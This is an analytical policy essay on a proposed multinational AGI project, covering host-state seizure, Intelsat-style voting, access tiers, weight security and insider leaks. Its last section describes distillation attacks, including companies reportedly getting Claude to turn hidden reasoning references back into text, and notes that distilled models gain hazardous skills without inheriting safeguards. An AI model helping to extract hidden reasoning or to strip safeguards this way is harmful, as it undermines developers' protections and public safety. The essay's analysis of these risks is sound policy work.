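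Lutnick first eased the controls on June 26, when he let a list of trusted partners use Mythos. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and had promised the government earlier access to future models for testing.

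In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to. S&P Global (2026) also quotes him saying that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

The shutdown of Mythos is worrying for MacAskill's founders because the government needed only a letter. It didn't touch the computers or the weights, so splitting the key among nine countries would have made no difference. MacAskill's project would probably hire an American company, and a similar letter to that company could cut off the other eight founders in an evening. Having half the computers abroad might not help, since "reexport" in American law includes sending a controlled item from one foreign country to another. From June 26, listed American agencies could use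 Mythos while foreign partners were still waiting for access. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes politicians around the world panicking about their dependence on American AI.

However, the United States only denied access to the model. It didn't seize or alter it, and Rozenshtein notes that it had a reason to settle quickly, because a long ban could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry. The other founders could also prepare for such an order. If a company outside the United States ran their half of the computers, with its own engineers and its own copy of the approved software, Washington would have to pressure their governments as well as its own contractor. But the chips and updates would still come from American companies.

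### What a host can promise

The usual legal protection is a host-state agreement, a treaty between an international organization and the country where it works. Switzerland's 1955 agreement with CERN makes the laboratory's land, buildings and archives inviolable. Swiss officials may not enter without the consent of the director-general or a representative. An AI project would want its treaty to state explicitly that model weights count as archives, and that the host may not gain access to them through the operator, the power company or the network provider.

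A host can also withdraw the privileges and immunities it has granted. Under Switzerland's *Host State Act* (2007), the Federal Council, the country's government, monitors how organizations use them and may revoke them or rescind the agreement if it finds abuse. The host therefore judges whether the organization has broken the rules, and an AI project would give it many reasons to object. A government that believed the model on its territory was helping someone build a weapon would be unlikely to stay out of the data center.

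CERN has some further protection because its site crosses the border between Switzerland and France, so neither country could take over the whole laboratory alone. It has separate agreements with each country, but the Swiss government's *Signing of the agreement between Switzerland, France and CERN* (2016) explains that some legal questions need a settlement among all three parties. A border would protect a data center less, because half of one can still run a complete model, while half of a particle accelerator is useless. CERN also publishes its results, so neither host would gain much by seizing it.

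The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, made a similar arrangement with Kazakhstan in 2015 to keep a reserve of low-enriched uranium there for countries that can't buy reactor fuel elsewhere. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves 'fuel bank' agreements*, the IAEA owns and controls the reserve, while Kazakhstan operates it under Kazakh safety and security law. The arrangement also includes a technical agreement and a contract with the plant that stores the uranium. Russia had to sign a separate agreement to let the fuel cross its territory.

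This resembles shared custody, with an international owner and a local operator, but the host has far less temptation to seize the reserve. Kazakhstan is already the world's largest uranium producer, and the reserve holds only up to 90 tonnes, about enough to refuel one large power reactor, of material that is far from weapons-grade. The Russian agreement is the more useful part of the precedent because a landlocked host can't guarantee access alone, and a data center there would need cables, spare parts and often electricity from neighboring countries.

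Neither treaty has yet had to restrain a host that badly wanted what was inside.

### Hosts and neutrals under pressure

In other precedents, the host did have a strong reason to act. The largest involves Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the European Union froze the Russian central bank's reserves, including about €190 billion at Euroclear. International law generally protects a central bank's property from seizure. Russia still owns the money but can't use it, and in December 2025 the EU extended the freeze indefinitely. The same month, its leaders failed to agree on lending the money itself to Ukraine, mainly because Belgium feared it would have to repay Russia.

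A host will therefore freeze an asset more readily than take it. Unlike frozen money, which keeps most of its value, a frozen AI model would probably lose its lead within months because open-weight models closely follow the best private ones. A founder that won its case after two years would get back an obsolete model.

The Dutch government went further with Nexperia, a chipmaker in Nijmegen owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. On September 30, 2025, the economy minister invoked a 1952 law that let him block or reverse Nexperia's decisions, because he feared that its technology and production were leaving Europe. An Amsterdam court then suspended the Chinese chief executive and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an outsider's management. Within days, China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which packaged most of the chips the company made in Europe. Carmakers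 began to run short of chips, and on November 19 the minister suspended his order, though the court's measures remained.

The Dutch authorities could take control of the company's board without taking ownership, but they couldn't make the company work without China. Founders of an AI project could create the same kind of dependence by making sure that no country has every part the model needs to run. Ordinary data centers wouldn't create it, because each site can run the model alone.

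A host may break a promise without any hostility, as India's vaccine exports show. COVAX, a program to supply COVID-19 vaccines to poorer countries, relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India. By late March 2021, COVAX had received 28 million doses from the institute and expected up to 90 million more by the end of April. Then infections rose in India, and the government kept the doses for its own people. Deliveries to COVAX resumed only in November. If a shared model could help a country through an epidemic or a cyberattack, the host would probably serve its own hospitals and power companies first, as its voters would expect.

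SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, tried to keep data from a host government by storing it elsewhere. It used to store copies of all its messages in both the Netherlands and the United States. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to get data from the American center, and newspapers revealed this in 2006. SWIFT then built a center in Switzerland, and from the end of 2009 it kept messages between European banks out of the United States.

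Washington instead negotiated a treaty, which took effect in August 2010. It let the Treasury request the data from Europe and required Europol, the EU's police agency, to check each request. The move therefore gave Europe a say over the terms, but American investigators still got the data. A similar say would be of some use to the founders of an AI project, though they couldn't get a copied model back by negotiating.

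Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than a hundred countries, and many governments bought them partly because Switzerland was neutral. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the company in 1970 and had it sell machines whose codes they could break. The Germans left in the 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018. Journalists exposed the operation in February 2020, and a Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that November that Switzerland's own intelligence service had known about it since 1993. Founders who put a model in Geneva should therefore inspect the chips and software as closely as they would in Virginia.

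### Attacks on data centers

A rival that can't seize a data center may still be able to destroy it. In March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones or missiles hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Banking, payments and delivery apps in the region failed. Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that these were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centers in any war.

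The attackers could take a site offline without hitting the servers by destroying enough of its cooling units and generators, which usually stand outside. Amazon's sites in both countries were still offline in September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026), and the company was telling customers to leave.

Iran struck the Bahrain site again on July 21. Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) reports that by August, Iran and the United States had together attacked at least five data centers, including one in Iran. Iran justified the July strike by saying that Amazon served American military intelligence. This was plausible because the US military ran Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's cloud for some intelligence work, but nobody has established that the damaged sites handled any of it.

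If one founding country's army used a jointly held model, that country's enemies would have a reason to attack every data center that ran it, including those in countries that had stayed out of the war.

The UAE is changing its plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus near Abu Dhabi. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) describes a likely network of smaller sites across the country, with air defenses and some facilities underground or inside mountains. These changes would make the data centers harder to destroy, but also harder for foreign founders to monitor, because they would need inspectors at every site and would have to get past the host's army to reach some of them.

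### Choosing a host

Electricity rules out many of the obvious candidates. Switzerland and Singapore each use about 6.5 gigawatts on average, so the UAE's campus at full power would need more than three-quarters as much as either country. Its 1-gigawatt first phase alone would add about 15% to either country's demand. Singapore gets around 95% of its power from natural gas, all of it imported, and from 2019 to 2022 it stopped approving new data centers because of the strain on power and land. The Gulf states have abundant energy and money, but missiles have landed there.

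All of the possible hosts depend on American chips. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have capped the number of advanced chips that Switzerland, Singapore and the UAE could buy, while exempting 18 closer allies. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of it. The UAE later got access to NVIDIA's chips by agreeing, among other things, to cut its AI ties with China. A host that has to cut AI ties with one superpower to get chips from the other isn't neutral in AI, even if its foreign policy is officially neutral.

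A "data embassy" is meant to solve the legal problem without finding a neutral country. Under a 2017 agreement, Estonia keeps backup copies of government records in a Luxembourg data center. Luxembourg supplies the building and electricity, but its officials may not enter the server rooms without Estonia's permission. Founders could ask for the same status for a whole AI site, which would amount to a small treaty enclave.

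| Host | Power supply | Defense | Legal independence | Exposure to chip suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Too small for the largest sites | Mountains and bunkers, but neighbors control the routes in | Long experience with immunities; joined EU sanctions on Russia in 2022 | High |
| Singapore | Small and reliant on imported gas | Strong armed forces, but little territory | Stable courts; imposed its own sanctions on Russia | High |
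| Gulf states | Abundant | Within range of Iranian missiles and drones | Rulers can change the rules quickly | High, with conditions on ties to China |
| Data embassy | Whatever the host supplies | The host's | Officials stay out for as long as the host honors the treaty | High |

The last column hardly varies, because moving a data center doesn't change who makes its chips. Chips also wear out and become obsolete within a few years, so the supplier keeps its influence after the first delivery.

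Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg suggests a more modest role for small neutral countries. The embassy works because it stores backups, which need little power, and because Luxembourg has no use for Estonian land records. Switzerland could keep a share of the key and a copy of the encrypted model in a bunker without buying any AI chips. It would then have a say in whether the model is decrypted but would not be able to run it. The computers that run the model would have to be in larger countries, where the risk of seizure is greatest.

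### Neutrality in a great-power war

The 1907 Hague Convention on neutrality in land war makes neutral territory inviolable and allows a neutral country to leave its telegraph lines open to the warring sides if it treats them equally. A neutral host could try to apply the telegraph rule to a shared model by giving both sides the same access or shutting both out. But if only one side was a founder, equal treatment would break the founders' agreement, and favoring the founder would give the other side a reason to attack.

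Norway, then neutral, faced a similar problem in 1940. Its Vemork plant was the only one in the world producing large amounts of heavy water, which French and German physicists both wanted for nuclear research. In March, a French agent persuaded the plant's owner to hand over the entire stock of heavy water, about 185 kilograms, and smuggled it out. Germany invaded in April, mainly to gain naval bases and protect its iron supply, and took the plant. Norwegian saboteurs trained in Britain wrecked the plant's heavy-water equipment in 1943.

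Norway's neutrality did not protect the country or the plant. The stock escaped because someone moved it before the soldiers came, and the founders of an AI project could also plan to act before an invasion. If a host looked likely to fall, the other founders could withhold their weekly shares of the key, so that the host's enclaves lost it, and then renew the shares without the host. The invader would capture the buildings, the chips, an encrypted file and an outdated share of the key. This would work only if the founders acted in time and nobody had already broken into an enclave.

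## Voting on use and sharing out access

Even if no host ever seized the model, the founders would have to decide what it may do and who may use it. Today Anthropic decides both for Claude Mythos 5.2, the less restricted version of Claude Fable 5.2, and it alone chooses which applicants get access unless the US government steps in, as it did in June. The applicants and the countries they work in have no vote on the rules.

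A shared project would replace the company's judgment with votes. MacAskill borrows his voting rules from Intelsat, the satellite organization his plan is named after.

### How Intelsat sold votes

The United States could have built Intelsat's satellite network alone. Forethought recounts that the country had a long lead in the technology, and that Comsat, a private company Congress created for the purpose in 1962, had easily raised $200 million. But the US government wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, which meant serving poor countries as well as rich ones and being seen to cooperate. It also needed other countries to allow ground stations on their territory.

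Nineteen countries negotiated an interim agreement on a global communications satellite system in 1964. Each country's quota set its percentage of the costs, ownership and votes. HMSO's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), the British government's printing of the treaty, lists the American quota as 61. The United States would therefore pay $122 million of the estimated $200 million cost and cast 61 votes out of 100. Britain had a quota of 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each, and Vatican City 0.05. The negotiators based the quotas on expected use, estimated from telephone traffic. They included long-distance domestic calls, so calls to Hawaii helped raise the American share.

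Ordinary decisions took a majority of the votes cast, which the United States had by itself. Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, prices and the type of satellite, needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member held. The United States held 61, so these decisions needed 73.5. The other members had only 39 votes in total and could not pass them without the United States. The United States also needed some European support, because Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 votes between them.

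If the members were still deadlocked after sixty days, the margin required for some of these decisions fell to 8.5 votes, exactly the combined votes of Canada, Australia and Japan. With the support of all three, the United States could then pass those decisions even if Europe was united against them.

The American quota started at 61% and would shrink as other countries joined. But the treaty limited newcomers to a combined 17%, so the American quota could not fall below 50.6% (83% of 61%). The treaty also made Comsat, which held the American quota and cast its votes, the manager of the whole system.

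In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. The votes may still have mattered, since a country that knows it will lose a vote has good reason to settle beforehand.

### How the American share fell

The other members accepted these terms largely because they were temporary. The interim agreement committed everyone to negotiate a permanent one, with a target date of January 1970. The Europeans expected to bargain better once their own technology had improved. The United States expected to lose influence later and wanted control over the important early choices.

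The permanent agreement took effect in February 1973, three years late. It needed approval from members holding two-thirds of the quotas, so it could not have passed without the United States. By then Washington had most of what it wanted. Intelsat had chosen the type of satellite Washington preferred and had reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

Under the new rules, set out in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), each member's investment followed its actual use of the satellites. No member of the board could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the others divided any excess equally. The board could pass an important decision in either of two ways:

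- At least four governors voted for it, and together they had two-thirds of the votes.
- All but three of the governors voted for it, however few votes they had.

The United States could no longer decide anything important alone, and it needed three other governors to defeat the second route, so it couldn't block anything alone either.

The US share of Intelsat kept falling as other countries used the satellites more. It was down to 23% by 1985, although about half of all Intelsat traffic still began or ended in the United States (Cowhey and Aronson, *The Great Satellite Shootout*, 1985). By 1996 it was 19%, still the largest of any of the 139 members (GAO, *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations*, 1996).

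The other members got satellite service, a return on their money and a growing say in decisions. They could also use inventions from Intelsat's contracts in the Intelsat system without paying royalties, though the interim agreement excluded anything to do with rockets. Europe had no satellite launcher of its own until 1979, and a presidential order of 1965 barred American launches of communications satellites outside Intelsat. So the United States shared the satellites but kept the launch technology that a rival network would have needed. In an AI project, the weights would be the natural thing to withhold, and Forethought has suggested sharing only some technical information with members.

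Poorer countries gained from Intelsat's prices. Intelsat cut its rates a dozen times in twenty years and charged the same for a given service on busy and quiet routes, so heavy users subsidized light ones. Cowhey and Aronson point out that the subsidy gave heavy users a reason to leave. The United States allowed private competitors in 1984, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

MacAskill's draft treaty is also interim. Its members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of achieving AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. But I doubt American control would decline as it did at Intelsat, because Intelsat's investment shares were tied to use after 1973, whereas MacAskill fixes the American share at 52%. Forethought itself notes that Washington may be less willing to trade away later influence if its lead in AI is growing.

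Lipscy argues in *Renegotiating the World Order* that competition among international institutions explains how willing they are to change. MacAskill's project would also face weaker competition, because it would have the power to forbid rivals from training comparable models. And five years is a long time to wait if the first AGI settles who holds power.

### What 52% buys

MacAskill would give 52% of the project's equity to the United States and 15% to the eight other founders. The 15% must be their combined total, because eight shares of 15% would exceed 100%. Divided equally, it would give each founder about 1.9%. Another 10% would go to outside countries in good standing. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to countries, companies and individuals, but only countries could vote.

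In MacAskill's summary of the plan and his draft treaty, both published by Forethought, most decisions take a simple majority, which the United States would always have. Major decisions take two-thirds. These include which company to hire, what limits to put on the model's values, when to deploy a model, whether to publish its weights, and whether to amend or enforce the treaty. The United States could block any of these, including enforcement against itself, because the other countries could never have more than 48% of the vote.

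Whether the United States could pass major decisions alone depends on who else votes. Shares that companies buy carry no votes, and presumably unsold shares don't either. The draft is unclear about whether the 10% of shares for countries in good standing carry votes, but it lists influence over decisions among the benefits of membership, which suggests that non-members' shares don't. The table shows the American share of the available votes in each case.

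| Who votes besides the nine founders | Calculation | American share |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 52/67 | 77.6% |
| Countries in good standing | 52/77 | 67.5% |
| Countries that have bought the whole 23% | 52/90 | 57.8% |
| Both groups | 52/100 | 52% |

Before the project sold any shares, the United States would have more than two-thirds of the votes. It would also have more than two-thirds if companies bought all of the 23%, whether or not countries in good standing could vote. To bring it below two-thirds, other countries would have to buy more than 11 of the 23 percentage points if outsiders' shares carried no votes, but just over one point if they did.

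Those purchases might never happen. Excluding a country that wants to join is itself a major decision, so the United States could use its initial two-thirds of the votes to keep buyers out and stay above the threshold for major decisions. It could also amend the treaty alone.

The draft can also be read as counting every share toward the total, including those that nobody can vote. Only then would the United States have 52% of the votes, as MacAskill writes, and it would need another 14.7 points to pass a major decision. If companies held the 23% and outsiders had no vote, those points could come only from the other founders, who have 15. If those founders had equal shares, a single refusal would leave 65.1%, so any of them, even New Zealand, could block a major decision, whereas under the other reading the United States could decide everything alone. The footnote to the 52% in Forethought's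 *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the note, doesn't show which reading is right, because it only justifies the figure, on the assumption that Washington wouldn't accept less influence.

MacAskill's summary also requires two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree to major decisions, which would remove most of the problem. However many votes the United States had, it would need to persuade five other founders, and any four founders could block a major decision. The draft treaty omits this condition. That is probably an oversight, since MacAskill says his rules meaningfully constrain American power, but only the treaty would bind governments.

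Even with the condition restored, the United States would, by design, still make the ordinary decisions. Forethought describes the core idea as giving other countries real influence over relatively few decisions while the United States runs the project day to day. The list of major decisions includes deploying a model but not choosing its customers. The founders might vote once to release a model like Mythos, and Washington could then decide who got it.

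### When the votes and the keys disagree

Votes are weighted by equity, but assembling the divided key depends on how many countries take part. If the other founders held equal shares, six of them would have only about 11% of the equity, yet they could assemble the key without the United States. They could then run the model on the computers outside American territory, even after losing every vote on the matter.

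Suppose the United States used its majority to give its own agencies more time on the model. If the founders had to renew their key shares every week, any four of them could stop the model by refusing, so a key meant to prevent a seizure would also let them veto everyday decisions.

A treaty could require founders to send their shares whenever a vote passed. A founder could still refuse, but it would have to break the treaty openly, and it might do that only over something as serious as a seizure. The software in the enclaves could also require signatures from members with enough votes, to prevent the six from acting alone. The United States could then halt the model by withholding its signature, so the signature requirement would protect the United States at the expense of everyone who feared it.

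### Grades of access

The founders can offer different users different versions of the model only if users don't get the weights. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues suggest making especially sensitive models available only when several parties approve (*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, 2023).

MacAskill's draft is simpler. Countries in good standing can buy access only to the models the project chooses to open. Oddly, the draft promises members no better access than outsiders get. Members get more profit, a say in decisions and the right to buy advanced chips, but no right to use the strongest model. They would presumably vote themselves that access, but unless the treaty made it a major decision, the United States would set the terms because it holds a majority of the votes.

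Intelsat's members had firmer rights. The interim agreement required the governing committee, as far as feasible, to give each approved ground station enough capacity to meet its users' requests. The permanent agreement required Intelsat to charge every applicant the same price for the same type of service.

A fuller scheme for a shared model might look like this:

| Level | Who gets it | What they can use | Who approves it |
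|---|---|---|---|
| General | The public in member countries and countries in good standing | The model with strong safeguards | Nobody, case by case |
| Professional | Vetted hospitals, laboratories and cyberdefenders | Fewer safeguards in their own field | A licensing office, using criteria that the founders set |
| Government | Member governments' civilian agencies | More computing time, with other members able to audit it | A founders' committee |
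| Exceptional | One project at a time | The least restricted model, at an isolated site | Six founders, for a fixed period |
| Barred | Nobody | Help with weapons of mass destruction, repression or secret changes to the model | Only an amendment to the treaty could allow it |

Mythos belongs at the professional level. The founders couldn't vote on thousands of applicants, so whoever ran the licensing office would have much of the power that Anthropic has now. The organizations that got Mythos back first in June were all American, which shows how a national government might run such an office. The founders could reduce this risk by making the licensing criteria a major decision and by letting each founder license some users of its own.

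Members would also have to ration computing time. If they divided a million chips in proportion to equity, the United States would get 520,000 and each of the other founders about 19,000. All the countries in good standing would share 100,000. Dividing by need or population would favor poorer countries but give the largest investor a reason to leave, as Intelsat's averaged prices did.

It is hard to define prohibited uses in an enforceable way. Intelsat's permanent agreement barred military use of its specialized services but not of its ordinary telephone service, and the US Defense Department had wanted to send all but its classified traffic over the civilian network. An AI project would have the same difficulty, since a question about moving fuel across a desert could come from an army or a trucking company. A ban on military users is easier to enforce than a ban on military uses, though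 an army could get around it by asking through a contractor.

### Logs and appeals

To enforce these limits, the project would need to record who used the model, when, and for what. That record would itself be dangerous, because anyone who oversees a flow of information learns a great deal from it and could misuse what they learn. Bluemke and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem. Intelligence agencies would also have strong reasons to steal a log of every question that nine governments had asked a highly capable model.

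The founders could encrypt the log and divide its key among themselves, as they did with the model's key. Software in the enclave would flag suspicious requests, and the founders could open a flagged entry only if enough of them agreed. This would protect most users' privacy. But the software would miss someone who broke a forbidden task into harmless-looking questions, and a government under suspicion could ask its allies to refuse to open the entry.

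Users who lost access would need somewhere to appeal. At Intelsat, users who weren't members could complain through the board, but the members' meeting could only consider the complaint and "express its views". MacAskill's draft has no appeal process. It takes two-thirds of the votes to decide that a country is no longer in good standing, which would shut it out of all AI-related trade. Under the arithmetic above, the United States might be able to do that alone.

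One remedy would be to handle emergencies separately from punishments. A small duty committee could immediately suspend a user it suspected of, say, working on a pathogen. The suspension would lapse after a week unless six founders confirmed it, and a panel that included judges from outside the founding countries would rule within a month. In the meantime, the user could keep the general version of the model unless that version was the source of the danger. The deadlines would have to be short because models go out of date quickly.

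### Iran's share of a uranium plant

A country can own part of a project, have a contractual right to its output, and still get nothing. In 1975 Iran bought an indirect 10% stake in Eurodif, a European consortium building a uranium enrichment plant at Tricastin in southern France. Iran held the stake through its 40% share of a company that owned 25% of Eurodif. The Shah's government also lent $1 billion toward construction and expected a tenth of the enriched uranium in return.

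The plant opened in 1979, the year of Iran's revolution. The new government cancelled much of the nuclear program and stopped its payments. When it later asked for uranium, France refused. The two countries argued over the loan until 1991, when France agreed to repay it with interest, about $1.6 billion in all. Iran kept its indirect stake but never received any enriched uranium from the plant.

Iran had abandoned its own commitments first, and France had understandable reasons for not supplying it. The founders of an AI project should still expect similar disputes, because a host that cuts off a partner will usually believe it has good reasons. Iran's stake was also large by the standards of MacAskill's plan. It was more than five times an equal founder's share, and as much as he reserves for all countries in good standing combined.

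A uranium customer can store several years' worth of fuel before a dispute. A country that depends on a model can keep the answers it already has, but it needs the operator's cooperation for every new one. Founders outside the United States would have some protection because they would hold their own computers and shares of the key. Countries in good standing would have neither, so after a dispute they could probably hope for compensation at most.

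## Whether shared custody keeps the model from spreading

A country that lost access to the shared model, as Iran lost its claim on Eurodif's uranium, would probably look for a substitute. It could steal the weights, recruit someone inside the project, learn how the founders trained the model, train an imitation on the model's answers, or build an equally capable model on its own. Dividing the key among nine founders makes the weights harder to steal, but it does little to prevent the other routes and may make some of them easier.

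### Stealing the weights

The usual measure of a model's security against theft comes from RAND, an American research organization. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts and lists 38 methods that could help someone steal a model, including password guessing, bribery and a military takeover. It defines five security levels by the kind of attacker a system should withstand.

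| Level | Attacker | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion |

AI companies rarely claim a particular security level. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a standard that aimed to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or the most capable states. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading companies were between SL2 and SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. MacAskill's project would need SL5, because a long lead would make it a top target for every rival's spies. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*,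 which sets out requirements for that level, is still in its first revision.

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the intrusion did not reach model weights, source code or conversations. This is mildly reassuring about how well Anthropic separates its models from its office systems. But an SL5 attacker might spend years on an attack, and RAND warns that most advanced operations go on for years before anyone discovers them.

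Splitting the key among custodians makes theft far harder, with a risk of 0.006% under the earlier assumptions, but giving each custodian a full copy of the model makes it easier. The two leaks that RAND cites both came from people with authorized copies. In 2023 Meta sent the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone posted them online about a week later. In January 2024 the French company Mistral blamed a leak on an employee of a customer with early access.

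Securing the data centers matters as much as securing the keys, because a thief could target the weakest site that runs the whole model. Every such site would have to reach SL5.

### How Urenco lost its centrifuge designs

RAND's experts disagreed about many kinds of attack but generally agreed that insiders were a serious danger. The best-known insider case in a multinational project involves Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium. Its gas centrifuges spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope that reactors and bombs need. The same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so their design is worth guarding.

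By the late 1960s the Netherlands, Britain and West Germany each had a centrifuge program. They signed the Treaty of Almelo on March 4, 1970, to combine them, according to Bannink's *URENCO 1970‒2020*. A committee of the three governments supervised the partnership, Urenco, and had to decide unanimously, so any one of them could veto a transfer of the technology. Each country eventually had its own plant, at Almelo in the Netherlands, Capenhurst in England and Gronau in Germany. By the end of 2012 Urenco had nearly 30% of the world market, the Carnegie Endowment (2013) reports.

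The partners divided the plants and the votes but shared their designs, so Dutch engineers worked with German drawings. In May 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job at FDO, an Amsterdam laboratory that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. He had only a limited security clearance, but FDO soon sent him to the plant at Almelo. In September 1974, four months after India's first nuclear test, he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his help. That autumn he spent 16 days at Almelo translating secret German documents into Dutch.

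His colleague Frits Veerman later said that he had seen secret drawings at Khan's home and that FDO's managers ignored his warning. FDO moved Khan to less sensitive work in October 1975. In December he went to Pakistan, supposedly on holiday, and stayed.

Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch group that campaigns against the arms trade, lists three centrifuge designs that Khan is thought to have stolen: CNOR, SNOR and the German G-2. He may also have taken parts of the more advanced 4-M. Kernenergie in Nederland's *Urenco/UCN Almelo* reports that a secret Dutch inquiry had concluded by July 1979 that Khan had been able to copy 4-M technology, but the version sent to parliament left this out. Pakistan based its first centrifuges on the CNOR and had switched to the G-2 by about 1985, according to Western officials cited by Arms Control Wonk (2006). In 2004 Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology to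 North Korea, Libya and Iran.

The partners were slow to warn one another. In January 1980, an MP asked Margaret Thatcher in Parliament why the Dutch had known of the breach for four years before telling Britain (Hansard, 1980). She replied that a confidential Dutch report examined how much officials had understood about what Khan was doing.

Several ordinary safeguards failed or were missing. FDO gave the most sensitive documents to a man who wasn't cleared to see them, nobody stopped papers from leaving the building, and managers didn't act on a colleague's report. Export controls were weak for decades afterward. A Dutch court acquitted one exporter over centrifuge-related goods he had sent to Pakistan in 2001, because the government had not promptly told him the sale was illegal.

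A divided key would have helped only a little. If opening a German document had required German consent, officials in Bonn could have asked who the translator was. But engineers have to read drawings to build centrifuges, and a key could not have stopped Khan from remembering what he had read. Model weights are easier to protect in this respect because hardly anyone needs to read them. RAND points out that people can do most work with a model through interfaces that resist copying. Urenco's partners later did something similar with centrifuges, supplying France with machines that its operators could run without learning how to make them.

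### Training methods in people's heads

Knowledge of how to train the model is an AI project's closest equivalent to a centrifuge drawing. RAND considers a model's architecture, the structure that developers choose before training, harder to protect than its weights. A description of the architecture is short enough for an engineer to memorize, and many researchers need to know it. Training knowledge can also leak from meetings. In October 2026 police arrested an OpenAI engineer, who has pleaded not guilty, on suspicion of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights, but a recorder in such a room could pick up plans and methods.

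Competitors can also work out a method once they know it exists. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several companies built their own within months, some with several times less computation.

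Adding custodians would probably make such leaks more likely. If each founder sent engineers to the project, nine countries would have people who knew how to build the next model, and some of those engineers would go home or change jobs. MacAskill's plan limits this by hiring existing companies to do the training. Membership might also reduce the danger, since a country with a stake in the shared model has less reason to train its own and publish the weights.

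### Copying a model from its answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. A competitor can do it too, by asking a developer's model a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers.

A student model can learn much more from a teacher model's reasoning than from its final answers alone. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, solved 0.8% of a set of grade-school math problems. Training on questions and answers alone raised its score to 3.4%, while training on worked solutions from Gemini, Claude or GPT models raised it to 52–55%. A small student can't learn everything a strong teacher knows, and the benefit was much smaller on harder competition problems, where the model scored 11% with answers alone and 12–16% with worked solutions.

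In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It reported much larger numbers in September (*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2026).

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges that Anthropic attributes to it |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
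| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Claude normally hides its full reasoning and returns a coded reference to it. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text. Anthropic also says both companies secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and saved the results.

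A company can avoid using Claude directly by buying other people's conversations with it, as Anthropic says SenseTime did. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers this harder to stop than direct attacks. He also reports that China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models.

Three American agencies made similar accusations in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and says that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American policy group SCSP, cautions that Chinese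 companies have also made real engineering advances, and that test scores can't show how much of their progress came from distillation. Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation cuts the computation a company needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

Filtering out dangerous topics isn't enough to prevent the spread of dangerous skills. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can help the new model gain abilities in biology or hacking even when those outputs contain little about either, because general reasoning carries over. The new model does not inherit the original model's safeguards.

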